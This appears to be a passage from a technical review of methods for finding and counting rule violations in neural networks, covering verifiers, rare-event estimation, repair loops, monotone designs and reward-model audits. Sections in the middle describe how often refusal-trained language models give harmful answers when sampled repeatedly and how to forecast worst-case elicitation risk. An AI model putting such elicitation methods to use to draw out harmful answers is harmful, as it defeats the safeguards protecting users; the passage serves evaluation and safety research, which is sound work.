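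The exact method calls an ordinary complete verifier many times. For each box of inputs, it checks whether the box contains a violation and whether it contains an input that obeys the rule. A box with no violations adds nothing to the count, and a box with only violations adds all its inputs. If a box contains both kinds, the method splits it in two and repeats the checks on each half. For a small example network whose two inputs range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the method finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 input pairs, a rate of 87.7%.

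This is branch and bound with a stricter stopping rule, which can require much more computation. For example, suppose we want to know how much of the toy reward's corner where quality and length are both between 2.9 and 3 is faulty, meaning that the slope in quality is negative. We first cut the corner into four equal squares. Ignoring single points on the boundary, the top right square is entirely faulty, the bottom left one is entirely clean, and the other two are mixed. Each further round of cutting halves the mixed area but doubles the number of mixed squares. After ten rounds, 1,024 mixed squares cover 0.1% of the corner, so between 49.95% and 50.05% of the corner must be faulty.

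The violation rate is certain to lie in that range, which a confidence interval can't guarantee. But covering the boundary between faulty and clean points takes far more boxes when there are more inputs. With two inputs, the number of mixed boxes doubles each round. With five, it can grow by a factor of 16 each round, which could leave about a trillion boxes after ten rounds.

Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Wurm builds a network M from such a formula, and the formula's solutions are exactly the 0-or-1 inputs on which M registers every clause as satisfied. For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or b" together have two solutions. A verifier can stop after finding one, but a counter has to find both and establish that there are no others. Nobody knows of a short certificate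 for an exact count that is as easy to check as a witness.

### Counting part of the domain

Marzari and colleagues also developed CountingProVe, which counts exactly in only a small part of the domain:

1. It tries an exact count with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If time runs out, it samples some violations and cuts the domain at their median along one input, so that each side has about half of them.
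3. It keeps one side, chosen by a fair coin flip, and goes back to step 1.
4. Once an exact count succeeds after s cuts, it multiplies the number of violations by 2ˢ to estimate the total.

Any given violation survives s coin flips with probability 1/2ˢ, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are badly placed. To get a lower limit, CountingProVe divides the estimate by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the reduced estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The program repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all t results are too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

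CountingProVe computes an upper limit on the violation rate by subtracting a lower limit on the share of safe inputs from 1. The upper and lower limits on the violation rate can fail separately, so the probability that both hold is at least 98.4%.

Marzari and colleagues tried exact counting and CountingProVe on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. With two inputs, the exact count took more than three hours, while CountingProVe took 34 to 45 minutes and gave intervals about three percentage points wide. In one case, the true rate was 20.78% and the interval was 19.7% to 22.6%. With five inputs, the exact count did not finish within 24 hours, while CountingProVe took about two hours.

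Under one rule for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The rule fails for 34 of the 45 networks. For one of these networks, CountingProVe bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours.

Plain sampling would have been much faster. At a violation rate of about 3.5%, roughly 1,100 uniform draws give a 99% interval of the same width, and running such a small network 1,100 times takes less than a second. Each violation among those draws would also be a witness. CountingProVe's intervals are therefore a poor reason to use it when the violation rate is a few percent.

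Splitting the domain is more useful for finding where the violations are. If every input in a box is unsafe, every point in the box is a witness, and engineers can keep the system out of that region. A 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools for covering the unsafe region with such boxes. On a small collision-avoidance network called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds with no error, while RF-ProVe covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On a harder task, in which one aircraft rejoins another in formation, PREMAP covered 78.7% in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe covered 90.1% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%. RF-ProVe's guarantee is only probabilistic, so its users should run the network on any point they want to present as a witness.

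Another approach is to sample data points and run a verifier for each. Sivaraman and colleagues did this and reported the share of data points that had a monotonicity witness.

### Reaching a rare violation in stages

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a number s(x) that measures how close an input x is to a violation, and a rising series of thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where reaching L_K means breaking the rule. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains, the probability of a violation is then a product of conditional probabilities:

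P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The adaptive version sets the thresholds as it goes. It draws N inputs, keeps, say, the 10% closest to a violation, and copies them until there are N again. It then moves the copies in small random steps that follow the original distribution but never take a copy below the current threshold. Without these steps, the new sample would contain only repeats of the inputs it kept. The procedure repeats until the threshold reaches a violation.

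On the toy reward, q + l can serve as the measure, because the slope in quality turns negative when this sum passes 5.9. For uniform draws on the full square, the levels would look like this:

| Threshold for q + l | Share of the previous level that passes | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4.66 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 5.58 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 5.87 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5.90 | 5 in 9 | 1 in 1,800 |

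With 1,000 points at each level, the estimate would typically be off by about 17%, if the random steps spread the copies out well. Plain sampling with 4,000 points would find only two violations on average, with a typical error of about 67%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of splitting, because moving the copies also requires running the function. All the points that pass the last threshold are witnesses.

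The method needs a measure that rises gradually towards the violation. The slope would not work for the toy reward, because it is 1 everywhere outside the faulty triangle and so does not show which points are closer to the triangle. The sum q + l works only because the formula is known.

For image classifiers, a natural measure is the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to this problem, using random steps in the space of images. Text is harder to explore this way because it has no equivalent of a very small change to every pixel.

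### Sampling where violations are likely

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes violations more common and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, each violation counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and other inputs count as 0. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the original violation rate, as long as every violation possible under p is also possible under q.

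In the toy reward example, about half of the draws from the corner square where quality and length are both between 2.9 and 3 break the slope rule, so 500 draws yield about 250 witnesses. This square covers 1/900 of the full domain, so each violation has a weight of 1/900. The estimated violation rate is 250/500 · 1/900, or 1 in 1,800, which is the true rate. Plain sampling with 500 draws from the full domain would find no violation about 76% of the time.

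But the corner sample would miss any fault elsewhere on the square, which would make the estimate too low. The usual remedy is to include some draws from the original distribution.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of short texts, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each distribution, they asked how often a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate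 of zero.

Of the two importance sampling methods compared, one uses gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position, but treats the positions as independent. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find tokens that work together. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

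### A rate without a witness

Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't search for a text that produces the token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activations just before the output layer and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 activations then give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD reports the share that would produce the token.

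QLD did worse than both importance sampling methods, but better than guessing a constant. However, it can work even when finding a witness is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

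Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same test. Their method, GA-AMLS, moves points through activation space instead of text space. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to recorded activations and measures the difference between the chosen token's score and the highest score among the other tokens. It then raises the threshold on this difference in steps until the chosen token scores highest.

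They found that the importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they found no text that produced those tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment hides such zeros but requires knowing the true probabilities. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

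The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate.

Neither QLD nor GA-AMLS gives a text that anyone can replay, and their artificial activations may not correspond to any text. The accuracy of both estimates also depends on assumptions about how activations are distributed, which can fail badly. For the hexadecimal texts, GA-AMLS greatly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a poor fit in the tails.

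### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A language model can also behave badly on rare occasions because it picks its words at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most predictable answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

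Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate these probabilities. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that produced harmful ones more often, then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

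Each harmful answer is also a kind of witness. The original model may never have produced it in a test, but running the model on the text gives the exact probability that it would. But an automated judge decides which answers count as harmful, so its mistakes affect both the witnesses and the estimate.

The estimates apply only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

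### From a small test to deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to people who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the smaller set to predict how bad the worst prompt in the larger set will be. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can distinguish between prompts even when none of their sampled answers show the behaviour, since one prompt may have a probability of 1 in a million and another 1 in 10,000.

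They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line in the tail:

ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

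Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent in the worst prompt's probability, written as a power of ten, shrinks in size by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and for 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

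Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

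A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that finds no failures would give a developer no forecast. The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which won't hold if users learn which prompts work. It also relies heavily on ten data points. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, because estimating the probability of any useful harmful answer took too many samples. Angell and colleagues produced faster estimates, which help with this sampling problem, and used them to forecast the risk from unseen prompts.

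The forecast doesn't identify which future prompt will cause a failure, but the developer can still sample answers to the riskiest prompts in the test until a failure appears.

### What each method returns

| Method | If it finds a violation | If it finds none | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | a witness, but no rate | a proof | the formula matches the deployed program; there is enough time |
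| Plain sampling | witnesses and an interval for the rate | an upper limit on the rate | independent draws from the right distribution |
| Edge or path tester | a violating pair | a probable upper limit on the distance to monotonicity | distance counts all inputs equally |
| Exact counting | the exact rate and whole regions of witnesses | a proof | a sound and complete verifier; very few inputs |
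| CountingProVe | sampled witnesses and an interval for the rate | an upper limit on the rate | a correct exact counter for small regions; uniform inputs |
| Multilevel splitting | witnesses and an estimated rate | no useful estimate and no proof | a measure that rises towards violations; well-mixed random steps |
| Importance sampling | witnesses and an estimated rate | an estimate of zero, which proves nothing | the new distribution reaches every kind of violation |
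| QLD and GA-AMLS | an estimated rate without a witness | an estimated rate, since neither needs to find a violating text | the assumed distribution of activations is accurate in the tails |
| Jones and colleagues' forecast | a forecast of the worst prompt's risk | the same kind of forecast | deployment resembles the test; the tail follows the fitted line |

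## What have witnesses revealed in small scoring networks, and can they guide repair?

A complete verifier can check a rule over a whole domain only if the network is small, so researchers have mostly audited predictors with a few dozen hidden units, controllers with at most about 100,000 parameters, and learned safety certificates.

### Predictors trained on ordinary data

In 2020, Sivaraman and colleagues trained networks on four standard data sets and used a tool called COMET to search them for monotonicity witnesses. The networks had three layers of 12 or 16 hidden units each, and nothing in their training encouraged monotonicity. For each data point, a solver held that point fixed and searched for a second input that formed a witness with it. The table shows how often the solver found one.

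| Network predicts | Feature | Expected effect | Test points with a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a car's fuel economy (Auto MPG) | weight | lower | 6.4% |
| | engine displacement | lower | 53.0% |
| | weight and displacement | lower | 54.7% |
| a house's price | number of rooms | higher | 7.9% |
| | crime rate | lower | 16.5% |
| heart disease | blood pressure | higher | 74.9% |
| | cholesterol | higher | 88.0% |
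| | blood pressure and cholesterol | higher | 98.9% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the solver formed the pairs. One input came from the data, but the solver could choose the other from anywhere in the feature's range. Suppose that, among patients who match on every other feature, the predicted risk of heart disease dipped only at very high cholesterol. Every such patient with lower cholesterol and a predicted risk above the bottom of the dip would then have a witness. Random pairs of patients could break the rule much less often than 98.9% of the time.

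Fixing one input also makes the search much faster. On the Auto MPG network, the solver took 48 minutes to find the worst pair in the whole domain for one feature. With one input fixed, it took a few seconds, because it had to vary only that feature. Tools have improved since then, and several now find monotonicity witnesses for the larger ACAS Xu networks, although they search for any witness, not the worst one.

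### Controllers for computer networks

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) audited three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for the next segment of a streamed video. CMARS decides how much radio capacity a group of mobile users gets. Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data. Pensieve and CMARS score every possible action and take the one with the highest score.

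Network engineers already know how such controllers should behave. For example, Pensieve shouldn't choose a much lower bitrate when the connection gets faster, and a tiny change in CMARS's inputs shouldn't cause a large change in capacity. Earlier audits tested rules like these around individual hand-picked inputs. Zangooei and colleagues used two copies of the network so that a witness could lie anywhere in the chosen input ranges.

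Verifiers can compare two scores, but most can't directly handle "the action with the highest score". Zangooei and colleagues' program, diffRL, instead writes a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Each query describes two related inputs, where one action scores highest on the first input and the other scores highest on the second. For Pensieve, a drop of three or more bitrate levels counts as a violation. Six pairs of levels are that far apart, so the rule needs six queries. The rule holds if no query has a solution, and any solution is a witness.

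In these checks, the inputs of the two copies could differ by at most 0.01 in each feature. A proof for Pensieve therefore rules out a drop of three levels after one small rise in measured speed, but not a drop of two levels or a larger drop spread over several small rises.

The most striking witness came from a version of CMARS that chooses among 30 capacity levels. Changing its inputs by no more than 0.001 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. In this example, the network had little traffic and few devices. In another version with 15 levels, a small change under moderate load cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. Zangooei and colleagues think the training data contained too few situations like these.

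A deeper network did worse on the same task. For the 15-level version with two hidden layers, a mixed-integer solver proved 42 of the 56 queries about small input changes and found witnesses for the other 14. With a third hidden layer, the verifier Marabou found witnesses for 41 of the 56 and timed out on the rest. These figures count forbidden pairs of actions, so they aren't violation rates, since one pair might fail on a large part of the domain and another at a single point.

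Zangooei and colleagues also checked copies of Pensieve that they had saved during training. In the larger of two versions, early copies broke the connection-speed rule in more ways than later ones, but a few violations remained at the end of training. Further training also introduced violations in some cases that a verifier had already proved free of them, so a developer has to repeat the check after every update.

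The choice of domain mattered even more for Aurora. When Zangooei and colleagues limited each of its nine inputs to 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved three rules about when Aurora should raise or lower its sending rate. On the full ranges, the mixed-integer solver found a witness against each rule, while the other two tools reached the ten-minute limit without an answer. The limited domain has only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the full domain's volume.

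Network size strongly affects whether a verifier can finish. Two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, earned nearly the same reward in training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries undecided. Using several tools also helps. Zangooei and colleagues used two, and for about 60% of the larger version's answered queries, only one of the two could find the answer.

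### Certificates that must hold everywhere

A safety certificate has to satisfy its conditions throughout a system's state space. One common type, a barrier certificate, assigns a number B(x) to every state x. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, set out the conditions, which in their simplest form use three thresholds with γ ≤ δ < η:

- B(x) ≤ γ at every possible starting state.
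- B(x) ≥ η at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ at the next state.

The value of B starts at or below δ and can never rise above it, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state, where B is at least η.

This argument fails if the third condition is false at even one state, because the system might pass through that state on its way to danger. Even a violation rate of one in a million is therefore too high for a proof. But a witness refutes only the certificate; the system may still be safe, and a different certificate might prove it.

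The small networks in the competition's cersyve benchmark are learned certificates of this general kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe another benchmark with a drone's controller and a Lyapunov function, which certifies that the drone will settle into a stable position. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the query would contain only ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to that network's version of the motion, and a real drone could behave differently.

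Alavi and colleagues certified much larger systems by using monotonicity, which means that a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. In a simple traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars elsewhere. They also assumed that any state above an unsafe one is unsafe too, as with congestion. They proved that every safe system of this kind has a monotone certificate.

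A monotone certificate is easier to check because its values at the corners of a region bound its values inside. Alavi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes. Let a be the lowest corner of a box and b the highest. If B(a) is above δ, then B is above δ throughout the box, and the third condition does not apply there. Otherwise, it is enough to check that B is at most δ at the state that follows b, since every other state in the box leads to a state no higher than that one.

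With this method, Alavi and colleagues certified a model of coupled oscillators with 13,659 state variables, laid out like a large power grid. The certification took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator runs. For comparison, they tried a method that repeatedly searches for a witness and retrains the certificate. On a population model, that method succeeded with two variables but had not succeeded with three after 12 hours.

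The number of simulator runs stays this low only if the number of boxes doesn't grow with the number of variables. The guarantee also requires the real system to be monotone. Alavi and colleagues assume this based on knowledge of the physics, and their method doesn't test it. If the assumption is false, a state inside a box could lead to danger even though both corners pass.

### Correcting scores without changing the network

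COMET can enforce monotonicity on a finished network by correcting its scores one at a time. For an input x, a solver considers every input that is no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in all the others. It finds the highest score among them, and COMET returns that score instead of the network's own. Sivaraman and colleagues call the corrected function an upper envelope:

u(x) = the largest f(x′) over all such inputs x′, including x itself

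In the toy reward, the upper envelope raises the score of the answer (3, 3) from 2.8 to 2.9, the same as the worse answer (2.9, 3).

The envelope is monotone because raising a feature only adds inputs to the set that the solver searches, and adding inputs can't lower the largest score in the set.

When there are several monotone features, the solver has to search them jointly. Suppose it varied each of two features separately and took the higher result, with f(3, 3) = 10, f(1, 5) = 8, and lower scores everywhere else. At (3, 5), it would find 10 by lowering the second feature. At (7, 5), it would find only 8, because reaching (3, 3) means lowering both features. Raising the first feature from 3 to 7 would then lower the corrected score from 10 to 8. A joint search includes (3, 3) from both points, so it returns 10 at each.

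A lower envelope instead uses the lowest score among inputs no lower than x. Sivaraman and colleagues used whichever envelope fitted the training data better. On test data, the mean squared error for fuel economy rose from 9.33 to 9.63 when they enforced monotonicity in displacement, and fell to 9.19 when they enforced it in weight. The error for house prices fell slightly in both cases, and accuracy on heart disease stayed at 85%. These changes are much smaller than the variation between splits of the data, so the envelope did not clearly reduce accuracy.

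Its main practical drawback is that every prediction needs a solver call, which took a few seconds on small networks and longer on larger ones. The guarantee also depends on the solver finding the true maximum each time.

An upper envelope can also spread an error. If the network gives one input a mistakenly high score, every input above it in the monotone features gets at least that score. The lower envelope similarly spreads mistakenly low scores to the inputs below. Neither envelope fixes violations of rules other than monotonicity. With the upper envelope, the toy reward still gives (3, 2.9) a score of 3 and (3, 3) a score of 2.9, so it still depends on length.

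### Retraining on witnesses

Developers can also add witnesses to the training data, but nobody knows the correct score for an input that a solver generated. For regression tasks, Sivaraman and colleagues averaged the network's predictions for a training point and its witnesses, then used the average as the label for all of them. In the toy example, they would label both (2.9, 3) and (3, 3) as 2.85. For classification, they gave each witness the same label as the training point.

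They chose witnesses that shared most of their features with a real data point, because a solver searching the whole domain might return very unrealistic inputs. They also computed new witnesses throughout training, so that old ones wouldn't keep affecting a network that had since changed.

Retraining removed an average of 62% of the witnesses on test data, but the results varied widely. It removed all 84 in one case, while for heart disease with both features, the average number of test patients with a witness fell only from 60 to 40. Predictions often improved too. The error for house prices fell from 14.37 to 11.66 when the retraining used witnesses about crime. Monotonicity seems to have made the network less likely to fit noise, although this improvement was barely larger than the variation between data splits.

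Sivaraman and colleagues got better results when they selected the retrained network that best fitted the training data, rather than the one with the fewest witnesses, and then used an envelope to remove the remaining violations. This combination reduced the house price error to 11.07 and guaranteed monotonicity in the crime rate. The envelope of the network with the fewest witnesses had a higher error than the original network's envelope.

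### Repair loops and when they stop

Retraining encourages a network to obey a rule at the witnesses but doesn't require it to. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied a stricter procedure:

1. Find the weights that do best on some measure, such as accuracy, while obeying the rule at every witness found so far.
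2. Run a verifier on the new network. If it proves the rule, stop. Otherwise, add the new witness to the list and return to step 1.

Correcting the known witnesses shows only that the network now passes on those inputs. It may still violate the rule on other inputs, possibly including some that passed before the weights changed. The developer can't know that the rule holds until the verifier proves it for the current network.

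The toy reward shows how repeated repairs can fail to remove a violation. Suppose a developer can change only the threshold, currently 5.9, and wants to change it as little as possible. The verifier returns the worst pair, (2.9, 3) and (3, 3). Raising the threshold to 5.95 gives both answers a score of 2.9, so this pair no longer breaks the rule. But (2.95, 3) now scores 2.95, still more than (3, 3). The next repair raises the threshold to 5.975 and leaves another violation. Each round halves the largest drop but never removes it. After seven rounds the drop is below 0.001, so a developer who can accept a drop that small could stop.

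If the developer can change the penalty's multiplier instead, one repair is enough. The first witness requires lowering the multiplier from 2 to 1. The reward then stays level inside the faulty triangle instead of falling, and the next check proves the rule. Whether a loop stops can therefore depend on which parts of the function the developer allows it to change.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always stops for linear models if the domain is bounded and has flat sides. The worst violation of a linear rule is always at a corner of the domain, and there are finitely many corners. They proved a similar result for single ReLU and sigmoid units whose inputs lie in a box. For networks with unbounded inputs, they constructed an example in which the loop runs forever. They left open the most practical case, a whole network with bounded inputs. The toy example doesn't settle this case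 because its loop changes only one number, while the open question is about loops that can change every weight.

The proofs that the loop stops assume that the verifier always returns the worst violation. In a talk about the work, Boetius and colleagues pointed out that most available verifiers return an arbitrary witness instead, and that the loop may then run forever even for a linear model. Their example is the function f(x) = θ − x for x between 0 and 1, which should never be negative. The loop looks for the smallest θ that ensures this, which is 1. It starts at θ = 0, and the verifier returns x = 1/6, so the loop raises θ to 1/6. The next witnesses could be 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. With the worst witness, x = 1, the loop would have found the right answer in one round.

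Boetius and colleagues saw no endless loops when they repaired image classifiers, ACAS Xu networks and several other small models, although some repairs failed. Verifiers that stopped at the first witness often needed more rounds than one that found the worst violation. On the image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks, the verifiers that stopped early still finished sooner in most cases because each round was faster.

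A quick gradient search for witnesses, called a falsifier, can speed up the loop further. Boetius and colleagues used one on an image classifier until it found no more witnesses, then switched to a verifier. The verifier often found further violations, so the loop had to continue for several more rounds. If they had stopped before using the verifier, they would often have accepted networks that still broke the rule.

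Linear models don't need the loop, because their worst violation is always at a corner and a developer can require the model to satisfy the rule at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues tried this on 100 small linear models used to look up database entries, whose predictions had to stay within a set error limit. With the stricter of two limits, 72% of the models satisfied the rule, compared with 58% and 30% for two repair loops.

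### Networks that are monotone by design

Another option is a network that can't break the rule. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input can never lower the value of any unit, so the output can't fall. This remains true with rounding if the computer always adds the numbers in the same order, because rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller one.

The simplest version of this design restricts the network severely. Alavi and colleagues note that a ReLU network without negative weights is always convex, so its slope in any direction can only stay the same or increase. It can't represent a score that rises quickly at first and then levels off, such as one where a longer credit history counts for a lot in the first few years and for little after that.

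Older designs avoid this restriction in other ways. Min-max networks split monotone linear functions into groups, take the maximum within each group and then take the minimum of the results. Deep lattice networks combine monotone look-up tables that interpolate between their entries. Sivaraman and colleagues compared both with COMET's combination of retraining and envelopes:

| Task and monotone features | Min-max | Deep lattice | COMET |
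|---|---|---|---|
| fuel economy: weight, displacement, horsepower (error) | 10.14 | 13.34 | 8.81 |
| house price: rooms (error) | 30.88 | 15.93 | 11.54 |
| house price: crime rate (error) | 25.89 | 12.06 | 11.07 |
| heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol (accuracy) | 75% | 86% | 86% |

COMET had the lowest errors on the regression tasks, but it needs a solver to make predictions, while the other two designs need only the network. The data sets are also small, so the comparison may not hold for larger problems.

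In November 2026, Alavi and colleagues introduced a more flexible design called a Max-Monotone Network. It passes the input through several branches and takes the minimum of their outputs. Each branch computes a maximum over weighted sums of the inputs, or over the inputs themselves, and then applies a small network without negative weights. They proved that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired on inputs between 0 and 1. The design is therefore not restricted to convex functions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

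Monotone parts can also make a network easier to verify when the whole network should not be monotone. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference between two monotone networks. On a box of inputs, the output is at most the first network's value at the top corner minus the second network's value at the bottom corner. Swapping the corners gives a lower bound.

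The toy reward has this form because its quality term and its penalty never decrease as quality and length increase. On the full square, the upper bound is 3 − 0 = 3, which proves that the reward never exceeds 3. The lower bound is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, although the true minimum is 0. The bounds are valid but can be too loose to prove a true rule. They also don't guarantee that the reward is monotone, which needs a separate check.

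Fingerhut and colleagues tighten the bounds by penalising the distance between them during training. Their networks' average R², a measure of fit, was within 0.011 of that of ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. On one task with eight-layer networks, their bounds were about 5% wider than those from α-CROWN, a bound propagation method, but computing them was about 20,000 times faster.

The design works less well for shallow networks. In one comparison of two-layer networks, its bounds were almost six times as wide as the range of outputs found by sampling, while a conventional method's bounds were 8% wider than that range. A stronger penalty can narrow the bounds, but it eventually makes the network's predictions worse. On a model of connected water tanks, the strongest penalty that Fingerhut and colleagues tried reduced R² from 0.9999 to 0.86.

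## How are witnesses used to audit reward models and answer checkers for language models?

Reward models for language models usually have billions of parameters, far too many for a complete verifier. Verifiers can handle only tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. Kaulen and colleagues describe two transformer image classifiers in the 2025 competition, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. To make verification easier, the designers used few layers and replaced one standard component with another. One of the reward models discussed below has 27 billion parameters, more than 350,000 times as many as either classifier.

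Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a verifier can't treat it as a set of continuously varying numbers, as it can with the pixels of an image. The number of texts up to any maximum length is finite, so a checker could in principle try them all, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of just 100 tokens, which is far too many to check.

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could write down the most important rules exactly. One is the invariance property that a paraphrase should get the same score as the original text. Verifying it requires an exact description of which texts are paraphrases, and no formula for "same meaning" exists. An auditor can define some changes exactly, such as adding spaces around punctuation, but these cover only a small part of what people mean by rewording.

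### Boxes around sentences

The closest attempt at a formal proof about text is safeNLP, a benchmark in the verifiers' competition. Its designers avoided all three obstacles by verifying only the last part of a system. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small network then classifies the embedding. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the small network takes 30 numbers and has one hidden layer of 128 units, about 4,000 parameters in total. One version handles medical queries, and the other recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that EU legislation requires chatbots to answer truthfully.

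To approximate "same meaning", the designers made variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it. They computed each variant's embedding, a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. The box sets a permitted range for each number. The network must put every point in the box in the same class as the original sentence. The benchmark has 1,080 such queries, and a verifier gets 20 seconds for each.

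A witness against this rule is a list of 30 numbers, and it may not be the embedding of any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. Anyone can run the small network on the witness and see the wrong class, but nobody can turn an arbitrary embedding back into a sentence, so there may be no text that reproduces the failure in the chatbot. Proofs have a similar weakness, because usually only a tiny fraction of the points they cover correspond to real sentences.

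Boxes contain a lot of empty space. If the variants lie along a diagonal, the smallest box around them also includes the corners far from it. In 30 dimensions, making every side 10% longer multiplies the volume by about 17. A shape that fits the variants exactly would take too much computation, so Casadio and colleagues rotate the box to fit them more closely.

Shrinking the region makes proofs easier, but a smaller region contains fewer new sentences with the same meaning. Casadio and colleagues found that regions built from actual rewordings made proofs easier and contained more of these sentences than fixed-size regions around each sentence.

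The box may also contain real sentences that don't belong there. In one example, the original question is whether the chat partner is human, and a language model rephrased it as whether the partner enjoys conversation. If the box includes the rephrased question, a network that classifies it correctly breaks the rule.

### Rewording real answers

Auditors of reward models work with text instead of embeddings. They take a prompt and two answers, one of which people consider better, and change the wording in a way that should not affect which is better. They then score everything again and keep the cases where the order flips. A witness of this kind has four inputs, the two answers before the change and the same two after it:

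r(x, y) > r(x, y′), but r(x̃, ỹ) ≤ r(x̃, ỹ′)

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, and the marks above the letters show the changed versions.

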